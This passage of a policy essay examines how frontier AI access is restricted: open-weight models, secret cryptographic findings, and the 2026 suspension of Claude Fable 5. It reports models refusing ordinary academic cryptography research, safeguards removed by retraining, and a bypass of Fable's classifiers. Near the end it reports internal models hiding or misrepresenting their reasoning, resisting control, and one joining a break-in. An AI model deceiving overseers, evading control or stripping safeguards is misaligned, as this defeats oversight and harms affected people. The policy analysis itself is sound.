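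The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote three American agencies as saying the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA (2026) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. British officials confirmed the discovery a day later and also saw no immediate threat.

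This handling warned defenders without giving attackers a method, but it also caused confusion. Nobody named the affected algorithms or said how badly the discoveries weakened them. Days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods, and many people mixed up the two. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using two of the most common methods was affected.

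More detail would have helped organisations decide which systems to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication can mean waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a cryptographic system. The companies' choice is hard to judge without knowing how useful the missing details would be to an attacker.

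Having few frontier developers made the secrecy much easier. Suppose each company that makes such a discovery has a 90% chance of keeping it secret for six months. The chance that three companies all succeed is 0.9³, or 73%. With 20 companies, it falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Merging the three companies into one project would raise it to 90%, a smaller gain than going from 20 companies to three.

A merger would also have removed independent confirmation. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is a strong sign that others could too and that the world needs to move quickly. If the government had run the merged project, officials might have been tempted to keep a weakness secret for spying, since the NSA's job includes reading foreign communications. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, needed safe encryption for their own businesses and say they urged the government to move quickly.

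VandeHei says the government's role is "like a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he thinks its approach to encryption is smart. The secrecy may have been justified in this case, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

### The cost of restricting a general skill

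After the announcement, the companies began to restrict what their models would do. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, reports that academics were getting refusals on ordinary cryptographic research that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic announced sweeping new restrictions while he was writing. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears a catastrophe for public research. He thinks the restrictions could give the NSA the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times over the past half century.

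The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports care in disclosing a discovery that threatens existing systems, but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery, so she thinks a slowdown would mostly hold back the people trying to defend against it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on which products people buy.

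Her distinction works well for human researchers, who can make a discovery and then decide whether to publish it. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because releasing a model that can find such weaknesses lets every user repeat the discovery. A company could reduce the damage Grubbs describes by offering full access to academic cryptographers whose identity it has checked. But somebody would have to choose the cryptographers, and researchers abroad or outside well-known universities might be left out.

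### When open models can do the same

Nobody has measured how far open models lag behind in research-level mathematics. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only on problems from school competitions, where it scored between 95% and 99%. Mythos Preview scored between 95% and nearly 100% and did slightly worse than GLM-5.2 on one of the three tests. The tests were too easy to show the difference between the two models, so a regulator who relied on them would have put both in the same tier, although Mythos Preview had weakened a proposed cryptographic standard.

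The gap between closed and open models in computer security gives a rough idea of the time available. If closed models gained the relevant skill in August 2026 and open models are six to seven months behind, open models would have it in February or March 2027. The delay could be longer, because the gap is measured from a closed model's release and these models are still unreleased. Using the weaknesses may also take far more computing than most people who download a model can afford. A hostile government could afford it, though, and might not need an open model.

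Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Before the discoveries, they had expected the move to take several years longer, and many organisations have fewer engineers. The NSA warns that some devices contain cryptography that may be difficult or impossible to update, so their owners will have to replace the hardware.

Updating a browser stops later attacks on it, but even organisations that change their encryption in time cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they are able to. For a diplomatic cable or a medical record that must stay private for 20 years, the delay before open models catch up is too short, however quickly its owner acts.

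Central control could lengthen the delay by keeping the strongest American mathematical models closed, but Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The extra time would help only if people used it to replace vulnerable systems. Once those systems were replaced, open models with the same skill would be far less dangerous, and governments could let more people use them for mathematics.

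## Ordinary models that become dangerous after release

GLM-5.3 could already build attacks on browsers when Z.ai published its weights. Other models may pass every test on release day and become dangerous later, because people who download a model can train it further, give it better tools or let it work for longer. A company that sells access to a closed model can notice and stop some of these changes. Nobody can do that for a downloaded copy, so regulators would have to account for them before release.

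### Further training

Training an open model further until it stops refusing requests takes little money or expertise. Petropoulos and colleagues report that since OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS in August 2025, hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared. Removing refusals doesn't add to a model's knowledge, but it gives users access to all of it.

Further training can also add a skill, which takes suitable data and more computing power. The person doing it may make the model more dangerous without meaning to, since a model that gets better at ordinary biology may also become more useful for making a pathogen.

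Before releasing GPT-OSS, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified the larger of the two GPT-OSS models as a skilled attacker might, assuming the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. Then they trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

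The released model scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained biology version beat human experts on those questions but was worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, an older closed OpenAI model, on only one of four tests, and by a single point. OpenAI had already judged that o3 would not give novices enough help with known biological threats to count as highly dangerous.

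The hacking version's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

That explanation is a reason for caution because it suggests that better general training would also make a model better at hacking. Z.ai later showed how large this effect can be by further training the base of GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another company with enough data and skill might have made a similar improvement. Few outsiders have Z.ai's expertise, but one that does could publish the improved model for everyone else.

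Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training data was limited and they gave the model only simple tools. But they did not give competing open models the same harmful training, so they probably overestimated how much GPT-OSS added to what attackers could already get.

### The safeguards on GLM-5.2

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI examined what people could get from the model without retraining it. The model refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious hacking purpose, and publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose.

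GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models, but more than the closed American models. CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions in an email or document could make the model act against its user. None of the publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

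The closed models had an advantage in these comparisons because CAISI tested them with the protections that the public gets, which can include separate filters for dangerous content. It tested GLM-5.2 without such filters, as if a user had downloaded it and run it on their own machine. This is a fair comparison of what users can do with each model, but it does not show which developer's training produced better refusals.

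CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Software around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, often called a harness or scaffold, supplies documents and tools, carries out the model's commands and determines when the work is finished. Users can replace this software without changing the model's weights. Even a short instruction can affect performance. CAISI used a three-line prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

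Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes a much larger improvement. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly rewrite the software around DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, and kept a change only if it clearly improved the results on 24 practice tasks. They tested the final version on 100 other tasks from a legal benchmark and compared it with the benchmark's standard software and three general-purpose programs.

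| Software around DeepSeek V4-Pro | Grading criteria met |
|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 3.5% |
| Goose | 23.2% |
| Pi | 45.4% |
| The benchmark's standard software | 63.4% |
| The rewritten software | 80.1% |

The share of tasks that the model completed perfectly rose from 0% to 5%, which put it between two of Anthropic's closed models, Opus 4.6 (4.2%) and Sonnet 4.6 (5.4%). Many of the improvements were mundane. The model had often done the legal work well but saved it under the wrong filename, so it wasn't graded. A regulator using the standard software would have mistaken these errors for a lack of ability.

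The comparison with closed models is rough, because 5% is only five tasks and better software might also improve the closed models. The benefits did not always carry over to other models. An earlier version of the rewritten software raised a related DeepSeek model's score by 14.4 points, but raised the score of Nemotron-3 Ultra, which is from a different family, by only 0.4.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found smaller effects on success when it compared three programs on 50 coding tasks with each of two models. For a given model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found that the same software can help one model a great deal and hinder another. Regulators therefore cannot allow for better software by adding a fixed number of points to every score. They would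 have to try several programs with each model.

None of these experiments involved attacks, but software of this kind also matters in computer security. Firms had shown this by using many older models in parallel to reproduce some of Mythos's findings.

### More computing time

Users can also give the model more computing power for each task, by letting it work for longer or try again. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take about four hours. A test with a small budget is most likely to miss a model's ability to do the longest tasks, which may be the most dangerous.

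In simulated attacks on company and industrial networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This improvement required no special skill from the person running the model, and it can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long run with GLM-5.2 would cost $46, so an attacker with $1,000 could afford about 20 runs.

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable model useful. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. Wallace and colleagues estimated that GPT-OSS could solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges with 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example while searching a copy of an open-source program for flaws. Hundreds of failed attempts on a bank's live network would be much more likely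 to attract attention.

More computing does not make every model dangerous. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a benchmark of health questions, every model soon stopped improving. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-OSS answer each biology question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its results. Newer models benefit more from extra computing than older ones, so an old open model will not catch up with the frontier just by running for longer.

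### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since users can remove refusals, some researchers try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training, they searched the data for documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

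O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers. After as many as 10,000 steps, the models still did poorly on questions about that material, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

Filtering failed when the researchers included a relevant paper in the question, because the filtered models could answer from it much as an unfiltered model would. Additional training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics could prevent this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without AI, so the model may add little.

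Even the retraining that the models withstood took only about 17 hours on two chips, which is little by an attacker's standards. Good data may be harder to get than computing power. The datasets and tests from the project behind the biology papers cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble.

Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of GPT-OSS's training data and roughly halved how much it used from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved, and found no clear effect on biological ability.

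O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking skills are also hard to filter out because they rely on programming skills that developers want their models to have.

### Removable modules

A filtered model can't provide the removed knowledge to anyone, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wanted to serve both the laboratory and the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method that researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic developed together.

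One method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive field. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the main network does so only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of modules the developer could keep.

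Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. At 800 million parameters, the modular model performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took about a fifth as much computing to train. In tests of models with up to 5 billion parameters, removal worked better in larger models.

The method also worked better than filtering when data was badly labelled. With half the labels missing, the modular model predicted text in the removed fields as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtered models. Both figures are well above zero, partly because general knowledge of language helps a model predict text on any subject.

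The removal withstood retraining on about half a million tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many in their attack. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker could recover some of the removed ability. They have not tested the method on frontier models or checked whether it survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. They also measured how well the model predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of how much it could help an attacker. They accept that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one if the two overlap too much.

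In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open models safer. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control (2026)* extends the idea to already trained models by moving dangerous knowledge into new parts of the network and then removing those parts. Some of the knowledge stays in the rest of the model, so the method needs an extra step to remove it.

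### Why safety researchers need weights

If governments restricted weights, people could also lose research like the work on safeguards. Researchers retrained models themselves and discovered how easily the safeguards come off. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could compare how the two sets work inside. Researchers who have the weights can also change part of a model to see what happens, and repeat the experiment years later.

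Government testers also benefit from open weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, CAISI needed versions with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get.

The alternative is supervised access, in which a company lets chosen outsiders examine its model or its evidence. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its worst-case study of GPT-OSS. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received unredacted documents and interviewed key employees.

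METR could not have learned this from the weights alone, because they do not show what a company's staff know or worry about. But under supervised access, the company can decide who investigates, what they may ask and how long they have. With open weights, a student no company would have approved can test an unpopular idea and publish the result.

*Deep Ignorance* shows that small open models are enough for some of this work, but a safeguard that works on them may not work as well on a much stronger model. If governments closed the strongest models, they would need to guarantee outside researchers the right to retrain those models in a secure place and publish their findings.

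### Setting a line at release

Testing an unmodified model shows only the minimum that people will be able to do with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore recommends that developers also test the model with the changes an attacker could realistically make. Regulators could also leave a margin for improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

A large enough margin would also close useful models, though. Suppose regulators decide that a model is dangerous if it scores 50 on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks. GLM-5.2 scored about 24, so it looks safe, but further training of the same base added 30 points. To allow for a gain that large, regulators would have to close every model that scores above 20, including GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in to its systems.

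Small improvements also add up across releases. A developer might argue that its model is only two points better than the best open model, so releasing it changes little. After 15 such releases, open models would be 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, as well as how much danger it adds.

Regulators can treat a decision about a closed model as provisional and retest the model when better software appears. Retesting a published model can still warn defenders, but it cannot bring back the weights. Tests are therefore most valuable before release, and someone must be able to act on the results. Forkast reported that in July 2026 British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking. Moonshot was due to publish the weights four days later, and neither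 government had the power to stop it.

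## Restricted access in practice: Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order

In 2026 the United States came close to testing the two tiers. Anthropic limited its strongest model to selected organisations and sold the public a version with the dangerous functions blocked, until a government order led it to shut off both. Rival companies kept training their own models throughout, so these events are evidence about restricted access and government control, but not about having only one developer.

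### Who got Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company first wanted safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

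Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the programme's first outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water and healthcare, sectors largely absent from the first group.

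Choosing organisations this way protects many people with few approvals, because a repair to widely used software helps everyone who installs it. But a small hospital with its own ageing systems benefits only if its suppliers are in the programme. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos.

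Axios reported in April that OpenAI was also preparing a model similar to Mythos for a small set of companies. A month later, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for approved defenders. Claw Times, relaying CNBC, reported that OpenAI did not intend the model to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Its main advantage was that it refused fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI was therefore restricting access to a version with fewer safeguards of a capability it already sold, whereas Anthropic was restricting a new capability.

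### What the approved users found and fixed

In a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not say how many of their more than 10,000 discoveries its partners had repaired. It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
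| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only 14% of the 530 had led to a known repair. Many were recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that had already been patched.

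Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A better model would not have helped those volunteers much unless it also did the checking and repairing.

The head start was shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, came out less than three months later. On 1 September OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for computer security, and that at first only trusted testers would get its strongest functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

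In October Anthropic moved to three levels of access that security teams can apply for. This is closer to a permanent system than to an emergency programme for invited partners.

### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to approved defenders with some safeguards removed, and Fable 5 went to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened each conversation with Fable for dangerous requests and sent those to an older model, Opus 4.8. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that requests were rerouted in under 5% of sessions on average.

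Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. The line between the tiers therefore depended on how well the classifiers worked.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

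David Sacks gave the government's side in public, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

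Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought that if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop.

Anthropic later tested the claim on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but an open letter from more than 80 security executives and experts also called the threat overstated.

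The government's caution was more reasonable on 12 June than it looks in hindsight. Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, and officials could not rule out that a trick which exposed minor flaws would also expose worse ones. A short suspension is reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. This could justify taking Fable offline for a few days to check for worse flaws, but it doesn't explain why the order restricted access by nationality. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have repaired the safeguards.

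### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

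Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the order's legal basis. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but his order applied to citizens of every foreign country. The larger problem is that the rules restrict the "release" of technology, and Fable's users never receive its weights. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service that its rules did not cover.

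The government could reply that foreign users might distil the model. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the rules do not count sharing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legal authority is at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count as controlled technology. But that reasoning would more easily justify blocking certain answers than blocking all foreigners. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

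### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

The settlement left the question of future controls largely unresolved. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three promises by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded: to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

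By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before launch, a first for any American AI company according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, releasing the model to about 20 government-approved companies on 26 June, but said it did not want this to become normal. Fortune (2026) reported that the strongest version had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold, because in tests on Firefox and Chrome it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore applying a stricter standard than OpenAI's. It cleared the model for wide release in early July, after CAISI tested it.

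### The review process

The government was already planning a more regular process. On 2 June President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The order expressly disclaimed any power to require licences.

Officials showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. A company can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, even the company's employees would have limited access to the model.

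The government had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups on the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework, and that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

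The framework exempts open models. The two-tier argument recommends the reverse, because review before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. The practical explanation for the exemption is that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the exemption also covers American open models, which the government could easily reach. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials were considering including them.

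Smaller developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some see fewer obstacles to catching up, while others fear that customers will prefer government-approved closed models.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. This is hard to dispute after June, because any company that declines a review knows the government may stop its model after release.

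### One order, every user

The R Street Institute objects that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers. That is a good objection to controls on weights that people have already downloaded, but a closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or rents, so the June order took effect within hours. Supporters of closed models value this ability to withdraw them. In June, the order took a model away from what Anthropic called hundreds of millions of people because of a weakness that other models shared.

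Competition limited the damage. Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to a model from OpenAI, because the order named only two models. If a single project had trained every frontier model, one order could have made all of them unavailable. Competition also made it possible to question the decision. Anthropic could show that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and as a private company it could publish its objections the same night. The staff of a government project would have had no rival model for comparison, and they probably would not have been allowed to object publicly.

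Outsiders could not judge the decision because the government did not publish its order or its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later and found no mention of computer security. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

This secrecy encouraged suspicion, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The later restriction on GPT-5.6 is some evidence that officials were really concerned about security, since OpenAI was not part of that dispute. But published reasons would have settled the question better than guesses about motive, and publishing them would be even more important for a central project.

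### Consolidated power and the safety case

The day before the controls ended, the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, published *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The paper argues that limiting access leaves a few companies and agencies in control of AI without repairing the weak systems that make attacks dangerous. The Center expected an open model as capable as Mythos within a year. Like the R Street Institute, it warned that American restrictions could push foreign countries towards Chinese AI.

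It favours spending the effort on resilience, such as faster patching and ways to detect an attack without knowing the flaw beforehand. It notes that the administration had instead proposed cutting the federal cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027.

Anthropic's own figures support much of this. Repair was the bottleneck, and GLM-5.3 arrived even sooner than the Stimson Center had expected. But building resilience takes time, and the restriction gave maintainers some. If Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the maintainers. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but objects to making restriction the long-term answer.

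Its claim that restrictions take money and attention away from defence is less well supported. The proposed budget cut shows that the government neglected defence, but not that export controls were the reason. Project Glasswing combined restricted access with free use of the model for defenders and $4 million in donations to open-source security. Restricting access and strengthening defence can work together, provided somebody pays for the repairs while the restriction lasts.

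### Models that stay inside the companies

Companies can restrict access further by never releasing a model. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used both models heavily for programming, work by AI agents and producing data. It had no plans to release Model 2, which it called one of many exploratory versions.

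Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that by November many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. The models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

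Keeping such a model inside the company would protect the public from criminals who might misuse it. It would offer less protection against a model that resists control, since an unreleased model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

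It would also concentrate capability without anyone deciding to centralise it. Suppose the leading companies all stopped releasing new models but kept improving them at the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch's general index. After a year, their staff would have models about 14 points better than anything the public could use. In May, the gap between open and closed models was only 8 points. The companies could use their private models to build better ones, while outsiders could no longer distil, test or study the strongest models.

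The government's review might not catch this, because it covers models that a company is about to release. A model kept for internal use may never be reviewed. The White House Accord calls for companies to monitor models during internal use, but it has no legal force.

Some insiders suggest giving outsiders the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company might then receive a promising molecule without access to the model that designed it. This would share some of the gains, but the developer would decide which problems the model worked on and for whom.

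A company that never sells its best model gives up revenue that it needs to train the next one, and loses customers if a rival releases something nearly as good. The employees who spoke to Mills fear that this financial pressure may lead executives to release a dangerous model. The same pressure is also the main reason to doubt that the companies would keep their best models to themselves for long.
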